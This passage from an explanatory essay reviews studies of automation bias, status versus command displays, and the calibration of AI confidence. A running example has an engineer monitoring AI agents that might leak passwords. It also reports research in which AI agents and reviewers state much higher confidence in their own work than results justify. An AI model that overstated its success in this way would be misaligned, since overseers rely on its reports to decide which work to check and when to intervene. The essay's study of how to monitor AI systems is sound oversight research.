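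Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that a common DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, an expert's estimate crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases make up the study's headline 7% rate of automation bias, which is in line with the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other medical specialties.

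The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the expert could not have abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If 100 assessments did allow this, for example, the experts gave way in 38% of them. But the advice may not have caused all 38 reversals. Estimates of this kind vary a good deal, and some experts would probably have switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one on a second attempt without any advice. No group repeated the task unaided, so the study cannot show how many of the reversals the advice caused.

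The AI also made the estimates more accurate on average, even though harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Most estimates can improve slightly while a few more end up on the wrong side of 25%, and a laboratory deciding whether a sample is fit for testing would care most about those few.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The number of overturned judgements was 19 of 280 both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but 19 cases on each side are too few to put much weight on that difference. The experts' movement towards the AI's estimates across all the images is better evidence. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the estimate to 1 for adopting it, they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically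 significant increase. A countdown on each image also differs from the usual pressure on pathologists, which more often comes from the number of cases waiting.

The experts' final estimates followed the AI's number more closely when it was nearer the truth than their own first estimate. In a regression that predicted the final estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.74 in these cases and 0.30 when it was further from the truth. Part of this difference may be a statistical effect, because an expert whose first estimate was badly off would tend to do better on a second try even without advice. Still, the experts probably had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but were influenced by the bad advice too.

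### When a reliable tool gets worse

A tool can also get worse after people have learned to rely on it, for instance because its input data have changed. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with recorded heart sounds. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians) each classed 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI.

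The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another sign of a malfunction.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They rejected some correct recommendations and accepted some wrong ones. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time, so to score 81% participants must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of its wrong ones they accepted. In the last block every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 42% of answers that were wrong all agreed with the AI.

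Some of those answers were ordinary mistakes, since people also misjudge heart sounds without help. But half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, which measured their unaided accuracy. Unaided accuracy did not decline over the four blocks, and from the second block on it was higher than accuracy with the AI.

Afterwards, only six people (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% reported a decline.

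Schlicker and colleagues had expected the participants who decided first to resist wrong advice better. This procedure is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think for themselves, usually by having them record a judgement before they see the advice. It made no difference to accuracy overall, but in the last block the participants who had decided first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%. The evidence is mixed, however. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study in which physicians deferred more when they saw an AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

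Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people abandoned judgements they had already recorded because they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that decided first, confidence in the unaided judgements had dropped by the third block, although the judgements were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI showed a clear drop only by the fourth. Over the whole experiment, confidence in the final answers and trust in the AI fell by almost the same amount, about a third of a point on a five-point scale, so the explanation depends on which fell sooner.

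Participants could reasonably have doubted themselves at first. Suppose a physician is right about three recordings in four, the AI really is 96% accurate, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 27% of the recordings, and the AI will be right in 89% of those disagreements, so she should side with it. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree on 45%. In a block of ten, that means four or five disagreements where she expected two or three, which could easily be chance. The change is hard to miss only when the AI is always wrong and they disagree on about 75% of the recordings. The procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe has no step where participants learned the right answers, so an increase in disagreements was their main evidence that the AI had become less accurate.

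The experiment's artificial setup also limits how well its results apply to hospitals. The AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings, always in the same order, and few real tools would fail so fast or so completely. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so it is unclear how much of the final drop they caused. Participants could not examine a patient or see other clinical information. Nearly half had no professional experience, although the results did not depend on experience.

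Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better able than individual physicians to detect this kind of decline, because they can track a tool's results over many cases. Similarly, the duty engineer sees one alert at a time, but her firm could follow up every suspension for a month and count how many were needless.

### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study medical diagnosis, argue that bad information misleads people whatever its source. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, a mistaken note from a senior colleague might have misled participants as much as a mistaken paragraph from ChatGPT did. The researchers varied whether the advice was right but not where it came from, so the result is as consistent with this objection as with automation bias. The experiments with mammograms, tumour cells and heart sounds didn't vary the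 source either. Even Skitka's students, who rarely missed an event without the aid, might have stopped watching the gauges if a reliable friend had been calling out the readings.

Testing the objection requires giving people identical advice under different labels. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with the marking of student work. The participants were 1,339 serving teachers in Greece, according to Silicon Canals. Each teacher reviewed a piece of work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. In one example, the work deserved eight points but had received five, and everything needed to see the mistake was on the screen. Goulas and colleagues independently varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and measured how far the teacher's revised mark remained from a fair one.

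The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the remaining gap was 22% larger when a harsh score was labelled as coming from an AI. For lenient scores, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant.

Teachers corrected the same wrong score less when it was attributed to an AI, which is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. But the result also supports much of what Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue. If the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, about four-fifths of it would have remained under the human label too. Teachers left many of the errors partly uncorrected whether they were attributed to an AI or a person. If the duty engineer behaves the same way, replacing her tool with a human adviser may not reduce her deference much.

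### Comparing the rates

The experiments used different measures, and the numbers cannot be averaged or ranked.

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation | 6 wrong instructions and 6 silences in 100 events | Wrong instructions that students followed | 65% |
| Mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | Wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong | About 55% to 80%, depending on experience |
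| Heart sounds, last block | 10 of 10 | Answers that agreed with the wrong advice | 42% |
| Tumour cells | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Correct judgements overturned, as a share of all assessments | 7% |
| Written cases | 3 of 6 | Adjusted fall in the average diagnostic score | 14 points |

Only the figures for the flight simulation, mammograms and heart sounds describe what happened when the advice was wrong, so they are the closest to 1 − *d*. Even these include some mistakes that people would have made alone. The students in the flight simulation could catch a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge that was always right, while the physicians had to interpret a faint sound. Although the students had the easier check, they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, and the joystick is a likely reason.

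In most of these experiments, the tools also made far more errors than a firm would accept in a tool it had bought. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people check less when errors are rare, so people could follow a larger share of a better tool's wrong recommendations. Real responsibility for patients or equipment might lower that share. The tools differed in what they offered, too. Skitka's aid told people which action to take, while most of the medical tools gave only a diagnosis or an estimate.

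In all the experiments, wrong advice influenced trained people, including specialists with many years of practice, but they resisted a good part of it. The participants who interpreted the heart recordings also rejected correct advice, and in ordinary work that may be more frequent than following wrong advice.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) provides some evidence from a trial in working clinics, where a language model issued a red alert when it classified something a clinician had documented as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these outputs and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered 42 outputs unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but judged the clinicians' own decisions unjustified in 716 cases.

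## Does it matter whether the tool reports a problem or proposes the remedy?

The flight aid in Skitka's experiment gave students instructions on which button to press, and they followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. An aid that only reported the state of the system might have misled them less. Researchers call that kind of aid a *status display*, and one that gives the overseer instructions a *command display*. The duty engineer's message, "suspend the agent and revoke its credentials", is a command. A status display would have shown only something like "possible credential leak".

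### Pilots in icing conditions

The earlier example of cockpit aids for icing comes from a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which compared the two kinds of display. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the design. Of 27 commercial pilots, nine flew with no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with none. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so pilots also had evidence independent of the aids. The aids were right 70% of the time.

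Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when its information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Pilots without an aid stalled the aircraft 30% of the time. Across both displays, the stall rate was 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

These rates imply that an aid this unreliable did more harm than good. With an aid that was 70% accurate, pilots would stall about 39% of the time (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), compared with 30% without an aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the rate without one. The 83% figure assumes that pilots would react to a more accurate aid's errors in the same way, but they might well check it less.

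Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful when it came from the command display, and when the pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition. Manzey and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to pilots following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. McGuirl and Sarter later tried giving pilots a running estimate of the aid's reliability.

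The effect of display type is a little surprising, since a trained pilot who knows where the ice is should also know how to respond. One possible reason is that pilots can compare "tailplane ice" directly with the shaking they feel, but have to work out which kind of ice a command implies before they can check it. This explanation works best if the command display omitted the location of the ice, and accounts of the study differ on whether it did. The study also had only nine pilots per group, and the status display too left pilots worse off when it was wrong.

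### The same warning in different words

The two icing displays differed in content as well as form. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) kept the advice the same and changed how they presented it. In their online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The summaries randomly varied in whether the man was white or African-American, and whether they mentioned that he was Muslim.

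Some participants had no AI advice. The others saw output from a language model that Adam and colleagues had trained in two versions. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and the unbiased version did not. Some of those who got advice saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence in exactly the cases where the recommendation would have been to call the police.

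Adam and colleagues measured the advice's influence with an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The odds ratio here is the odds of calling the police when the model suggested it, divided by the odds when it did not. A ratio of 1 means the suggestion made no difference.

For clinicians who saw the biased model's recommendations, the odds ratio was 2.82. If such a clinician called the police in 30% of cases where the model recommended medical help, they would call the police in about 55% of cases where it recommended doing so. For clinicians who saw the biased model's flags, the ratio was 0.87. That would be a drop from 30% to 27%, which could easily be due to chance. The table gives all the ratios with their 95% confidence intervals.

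| How the model suggested the police | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 2.87 (1.95 to 4.21) |
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 3.82 (2.66 to 5.48) |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) | 1.18 (0.80 to 1.73) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.43) |

Participants without advice showed no detectable bias against African-American or Muslim men. When clinicians saw the biased model's recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a man described as Muslim. Non-experts showed similar disparities, with odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.72. Neither group showed a detectable disparity when the biased model only raised flags.

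Given the instructions, a flag for violence already implied calling the police, so it is striking that the wording made such a difference. But part of the gap may come from the study's design. Participants in the recommendation groups saw explicit advice on every call, so their odds ratios compare advice to call the police with advice to call for medical help. The ratios for the flag groups compare a flag with no message, which would tend to make them smaller even if people took flags and recommendations equally seriously.

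The unbiased model also had less influence when it gave flags instead of recommendations. Non-experts responded strongly to its recommendations but not clearly to its flags. Clinicians responded to its flags and ignored the biased model's, although the two confidence intervals overlap. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, the flags left clinicians room to use their own judgement. The analysis measured how much the advice influenced people, so it can't show whether the unbiased model's advice led to better decisions.

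### A recommended route that missed a better one

A recommendation can also do harm by drawing attention away from a better option. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, tested eight helicopter pilots in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The pilots had to fly between targets by the shortest route that avoided bad weather. They used three displays:

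- The baseline display was a map of the helicopter, the targets and the weather.
- The advisory display added a recommended route.
- The constraint-based display instead added the area where a turn would be safe and rings showing how much distance a turn there would add, and left pilots to choose the route.

Both aids covered only routes with a single turn. In one test, the shortest route had two turns and went through a gap between two areas of bad weather. In the other test, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map, but the aids' calculations left it out. Each pilot faced both situations with every display, which gave 16 decisions per display. Pilots made the best choice in 14 of 16 decisions with the baseline display, 14 with the constraint-based display and 6 with the advisory display.

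In Friesen and colleagues' study, only two of the eight pilots flew through the gap when the advisory display recommended a route. All eight did with the plain map, and seven did with the constraint-based display. When new weather appeared, four pilots chose the shorter way round with the advisory display, six with the map and seven with the constraint-based display. This second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

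The route recommended to the pilots now ran straight through the bad weather, and they could see that it was wrong. But half of them went round on the side the aid had suggested, even though that was now the longer way. They rejected the recommendation but were still influenced by it. A seeded error test, in which an organisation slips known wrong recommendations into normal work, would miss this influence if it recorded only whether people followed the advice as given.

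Pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory display, especially in the new weather, where its advice was plainly wrong. Friesen and colleagues suggest that pilots may have been rating convenience, or may not have realised they had made a worse choice. Some pilots found the constraint-based display hard to learn and said it took a lot of work to use properly. Pilots also made no more good decisions with it than with the plain map.

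Eight pilots is a very small sample, and the researchers designed the situations to expose the aids' limits. The advisory display did help on the course without new weather, where pilots using it never overestimated how far their fuel would take them over the whole course. They overestimated four times with the baseline display and five times with the constraint-based one.

### A preference for taking action

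Command displays usually show instructions to act, and people may find such instructions appealing whatever their source. Skitka's NASA report describes three studies that tested this with written scenarios. In each scenario, a computer and a set of ordinary gauges disagreed, and the students taking part knew how reliable each one was.

In the first study, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with a damaged engine. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no clear preference when the two were equally reliable.

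In the other two studies, students chose between acting and doing nothing. Sixty-nine decided whether to stop a car that might be overheating, and 61 decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. For some students the computer indicated a problem and the gauges showed nothing wrong, and for others it was the reverse. Students again showed no general preference for the computer, but they favoured whichever source called for action. The average scores in the reactor study imply that students chose a shutdown about 68% of the time when the computer recommended it and 69% when the gauges did.

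Skitka calls this an action bias, but some of it was probably sensible, for the same reason that the engineer can be right to suspend an agent over a small chance of a leak. Students favoured stopping the car in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one. Their preference for shutting down the reactor was strongest when overheating could release harmful radioactivity. The preference is harder to defend in the version with no health hazard, where it was weaker but persisted even though an emergency shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours.

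The duty engineer may therefore give extra weight to "suspend the agent" simply because it proposes an action. She might be less persuaded by "leave the agent running", even from an equally accurate tool. But the students faced no real consequences, so a professional might respond differently.

Skitka also concludes that students who followed the flight aid's wrong instructions in the simulator experiments had probably failed to check the gauges, since students did not favour the computer when they had both readings in front of them. A designer could try to reduce such errors by putting the evidence next to the recommendation. Another option, which Jain and colleagues have tested with AI assistance, is to show the evidence without a verdict.

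### What the wider evidence shows

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average correlation of 0.51) and worse performance after it failed (−0.34). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, and Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares it to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. The harm seemed most likely when a tool went beyond analysing information and began to help choose an action, as when a status display becomes a command display.

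This is weaker evidence about wrong recommendations than it appears, because the failures in that comparison were breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. A tool that gives an engineer a wrong recommendation still seems to be working.

Manzey and colleagues tested a wrong diagnosis in their simulated life-support system, with 14 volunteers using each version of the aid. Six followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, seven when it also listed the repairs, and five when it could carry out the repairs itself. These differences were not statistically significant, though with groups this small, only a large difference could have been detected. All three versions also gave the same wrong diagnosis, so a volunteer who believed it would have ordered the wrong repair with or without a list.

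Of the 18 volunteers who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to show that it was wrong. They had spent less time on each reading than the volunteers who caught the error. Putting the evidence beside a recommendation may therefore help little if people only glance at it.

The life-support experiment also shows that a "status display" can present either a conclusion or the evidence for one. For example, "possible credential leak" is a conclusion, while "the agent opened a password file and then connected to an outside server" is evidence for it. Sarter and Schroeder's status display and the simplest version of the life-support aid both gave people a conclusion, and both misled them when that conclusion was wrong. Pilots in the Delft study chose well with a plain map that gave them only the facts.

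Manzey and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with conflicting results. Rovira and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced the accuracy of command-and-control decisions most when the aid recommended a single best option. Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator objected. People using the second aid spent longer checking its diagnoses, though differences in time pressure make that result hard to interpret.

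Most of the experiments in the 2014 analysis took place in laboratories, and the effect may be weaker among professionals in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator and found no support for the lumberjack effect. On their measure, operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation.

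In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object that the failure in that study was in a plant valve, while the operators' aid kept working. A working aid could easily help people deal with a broken valve. They add that the study had few crews and no measure of routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern. They accept, however, that the question remains open for complex workplaces. The valve objection seems decisive for the duty engineer's case, because she is concerned with what happens when the recommender itself is wrong.

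### When proposing the remedy is worthwhile

A command display can still be the better choice if its advice is usually right. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *G* the extra benefit of a command over a status report when the tool is right, and *H* the extra harm when it is wrong. The command display is better on average when:

a × G > (1 − a) × H

If a wrong command does nine times as much extra harm as a right one does extra good, the tool must be right more than 90% of the time for commands to help on balance. The extra benefit may be small for people who already know the remedy. Manzey and colleagues' trained volunteers took 28.3 seconds on average to order the correct repair with only a diagnosis, and 28.5 seconds with a list of recommended actions as well. Only the version that could carry out the actions itself made them faster, at 20.9 seconds.

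Less experienced people may gain more from a tool that proposes the remedy. Bragg and colleagues surveyed regional airline pilots and found gaps and misconceptions about icing in the 386 replies. A pilot who doesn't know how to respond to tailplane ice will get little help from a display that only reports it. But novices may also be less able to recognise a wrong command, just as the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were less able to recognise wrong suggestions.

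Time pressure is the strongest reason to recommend a remedy. Even after the icing results, Bragg and colleagues thought command displays might be preferable for an urgent problem such as a stall, where pilots must respond immediately and some wrong actions may be acceptable. They favoured status displays when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when pilots had more time to decide.

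Aviation has since adopted command aids for this kind of hazard. SKYbrary's *SE134* (2022) describes a safety measure to include pitch guidance on all new aircraft types, to help stop pilots raising the nose too far when the aircraft is low on energy or its aerodynamics have deteriorated. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, uses both kinds of display, first a traffic warning and then a command.

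A status display alone would be impractical for that last step. Five seconds leave pilots little time to work out a manoeuvre from the positions of two aircraft, and neither crew can safely choose one without knowing what the other will do.

A status display can take too much effort to be practical, even when there is no emergency. Some of the Delft pilots never set a turning point on the constraint-based display, although that was one of its main functions. The number of reports matters too. If the duty engineer needs half an hour to investigate each report and choose a remedy, 40 reports a week would take her 20 hours. At 400 a week, she would need 200 hours and would have to leave most of them unread.

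## Can the tool's stated probabilities be trusted, and do they help?

An engineer who receives 400 reports a week has to choose which ones to read, and the obvious way to choose is by the tool's stated confidence. She could immediately approve suspensions marked 95% and spend her time on those marked 60%. That plan makes sense only if the percentages are accurate, and her firm can check them against its own records.

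### Comparing stated and observed rates

Suppose the firm investigates 400 past recommendations, works out which were right, and groups them by the tool's stated confidence. The result is a *reliability table*.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Observed rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 15 points |
| 95% | 100 | 81 | 81% | 14 points |

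The tool was overconfident at every level. This is most harmful when the stated probability is above the threshold for acting and the true one is below it. If the firm requires a 93.75% chance of a leak before it takes its deployment system offline, a recommendation marked 95% meets that threshold even though the true rate is 81%.

A common summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error*. It averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight, and ignores their direction. Here it is 11.5 percentage points, or 0.115. As ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, point out, the result depends on how one draws the groups, so they prefer the *Brier score*, which needs no groups:

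Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Of the 200 recommendations marked 80%, the 130 right ones each contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the 70 wrong ones each contribute (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.25. If the tool had marked them all 65%, the share that were right, it would have scored 0.2275, the lowest possible for any single figure. The 80% label did no better on this measure than marking them all 50%, which would also have scored 0.25.

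Two hundred cases are enough to rule out bad luck. A tool that was right 80% of the time would get about 160 of them right, and almost never as few as 130. With only 20 cases, such a tool would get 13 or fewer right about 9% of the time, so the firm could not conclude much.

### Calibrated but useless

The firm could fix the 80% group by relabelling it 65%. Those 200 recommendations would then be perfectly calibrated, but the engineer would know no more than before about which 70 were wrong.

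Another tool might mark 100 of the same recommendations as 95% likely to be right and the other 100 as 35% likely. If 95 of the first group and 35 of the second prove right, this tool is also perfectly calibrated, and its recommendations are right just as often overall. But the engineer could find 65 of the 70 wrong ones by reading only the group marked 35%. The Brier score drops to 0.1375.

The relabelled tool lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher scores to right recommendations than to wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC (also called the AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a tool that marks everything 65%, 0.83 for the one that uses 95% and 35%, and 1 for a perfect ranking.

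In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers estimated the chance that a coding agent's fix was correct. For one model, a standard statistical adjustment could reduce the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment does not change the order of the estimates, and their AUROC was only 0.58, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, which is chance level. A firm using the adjusted reviewer could truthfully say it was calibrated, but its engineers would still have little idea which fixes to check.

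### What the percentage refers to

A firm can usually check a diagnosis afterwards. If the tool puts the chance of a leak at 85%, someone can read the log and find out whether the agent leaked anything. A remedy is harder to check because "suspend the agent, 85% confident" could mean any of these:

- There is an 85% chance that the agent is leaking passwords.
- There is an 85% chance that no harm will follow if the engineer suspends it.
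- There is an 85% chance that suspending it will prevent harm that would otherwise have happened.

Suppose the engineer suspends 100 sessions on the tool's advice and 98 of them end without harm. If 95 would have ended without harm anyway, the suspensions made a difference in only three, even though the success rate looks like 98%. Assuming every real leak would have done harm, it is accurate to say of the same 100 sessions that 5% had a real leak, 98% ended without harm, and 3% avoided harm because they were suspended.

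The engineer needs the 3% figure to decide whether to act. At the losses used earlier, 1 unit for a suspension and 20 for a leak, the suspensions caused 100 units of loss and prevented 60, so she would have done better to ignore the tool, despite its 98% success rate.

Nobody sees how the 98 sessions would have ended without the suspensions. If the engineer declines a suspension, she may find out whether there was a leak, but not whether the suspension would have stopped it. A firm that scores only the recommendations she accepts will also overestimate the tool's accuracy if she declines the ones she doubts and her doubts are often justified.

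A firm could estimate the missing figure with a randomised trial. It could suspend a random half of the agents that trigger low-risk alerts, leave the rest running under closer watch, and compare how many sessions end in harm. If the rates are 2% with suspension and 5% without, suspension prevents harm in 3% of sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the firm would need about 590 sessions in each group, which would take nearly seven months at 40 recommendations a week. The firm could instead withhold the remedy from a smaller random share of alerts, such as one in twenty. This would take longer, but the firm could keep doing it permanently.

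A sensible firm would not let a probable leak of important passwords continue for the sake of an experiment, but it could randomise between two remedies, such as suspending the agent and cutting its network access, to learn which works better.

Researchers who study AI agents can often make this comparison more easily, because they can run the same task with and without the intervention. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail, which it did very well on new tasks (AUROC 0.94). When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, they had the model intervene by either undoing the agent's last action or warning the agent.

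One agent answered 64% of a set of multi-step questions correctly by itself. With the interventions, its success rate fell to 38.5% at best. The interventions rescued some runs that would have failed but ruined more that would have succeeded. A high probability of failure is therefore not enough to show that intervening will help.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks before deployment to measure how often interventions help and how often they do harm. In a simulated household where one agent failed about 89% of the time, their pilot found that interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. Because failures were so common, these rates predicted a small net gain, and in the full test the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

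### How accurate language models' stated confidence is

Many newer recommenders use language models, and the simplest way to get a probability from one is to ask for it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models and 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 did worse than random guessing, and the worst scored 0.367.

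The best models were reasonably good at judging single answers, but results on agent tasks, where success depends on many steps, have mostly been worse. Kaddour and colleagues had an agent write fixes for 100 difficult software tasks, then had a reviewer built on the same model read the code and estimate the chance that each fix was correct. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success at command-line tasks before they started. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and then predict their score on hidden tests.

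| When the model gave its estimate | Model | Average overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before a command-line task | GLM-5.2 | 13 to 15 points |
| Before a command-line task | Qwen3.5-9B | 38 to 41 points |
| Halfway through a research task | Five open-weight models | 46 points |
| After reviewing a software fix | Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points |
| After reviewing a software fix | GPT-5.2-Codex | 38 points |
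| After reviewing a software fix | Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points |
| After rebuilding a program | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 20 points |

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested two later models. GPT-5.6 Sol was still overconfident, but Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. If a firm had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's estimates by hand, doing the same after upgrading to Opus 5 would make the estimates less accurate. Opus 5 could still be badly overconfident on a particular task. On one large program, both models estimated their scores at around 70%, but the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. The developers of both models have since released newer ones, which may differ again.

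The reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues are the most similar to a recommender, because they judged finished work. They were also overconfident about fixes written by other companies' models, so favouritism towards their own model's work cannot explain the result. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the fix was correct, reduced the overconfidence. One fix that failed was a plausible one-line change. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the required information.

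For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates by about the same amount for good and bad fixes, so the reviewer was no better at telling them apart. With the other two models, the estimates fell further for bad fixes, but with only 100 tasks this could have been chance.

The timing of the estimate matters too. Li and colleagues found that agents' confidence at the end of research runs separated successes from failures fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60. They think this is because agents often abandon one line of search for another, so confidence in the current line poorly predicts how the run will end. Confidence was more informative halfway through command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78, perhaps because earlier file changes limit what an agent can do later.

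For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better than interrupting it halfway. But the duty engineer cannot wait until a session ends to learn whether an agent is leaking passwords, so she has to use the less reliable estimates made during the session.

The overconfidence may have several causes at once. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already chosen instead of criticising it. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that access to web search and similar tools made agents more overconfident. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to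 that information. The stated confidence became considerably more accurate when the models were adjusted to make it follow the internal information.

Training can also improve calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes rewarding a small language model when the confidence it stated at each step matched the eventual outcome of the run. On tasks in a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model had mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task, which is closer to what the engineer wants to know about a session in progress.

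All these experiments measured confidence that an answer was correct or a task would succeed, and the researchers could check those outcomes. They do not show how accurately a model would judge whether suspending an agent makes a difference.

### When the kind of case changes

A tool can lose its calibration when the mix of alerts changes, even if the tool itself stays the same. Suppose it gives 80% confidence to two kinds of alert. Alerts about password files are right 90% of the time, and alerts about backups are right 50% of the time. If three-quarters of the alerts are about password files, 80% are right overall, which matches the stated confidence. If the firm then schedules more backups, so that five-eighths of the alerts are about backups, only 65% are right overall.

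Methods that improve calibration on one set of questions do not always work on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on some languages or subjects and tested them on others. One version of its method worked well on familiar questions, but when the type of mathematics problem changed, it was less well calibrated than the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer. Another version did better on unfamiliar questions, with a calibration error of 0.08 after a change of language, compared with 0.14 for the word probabilities.

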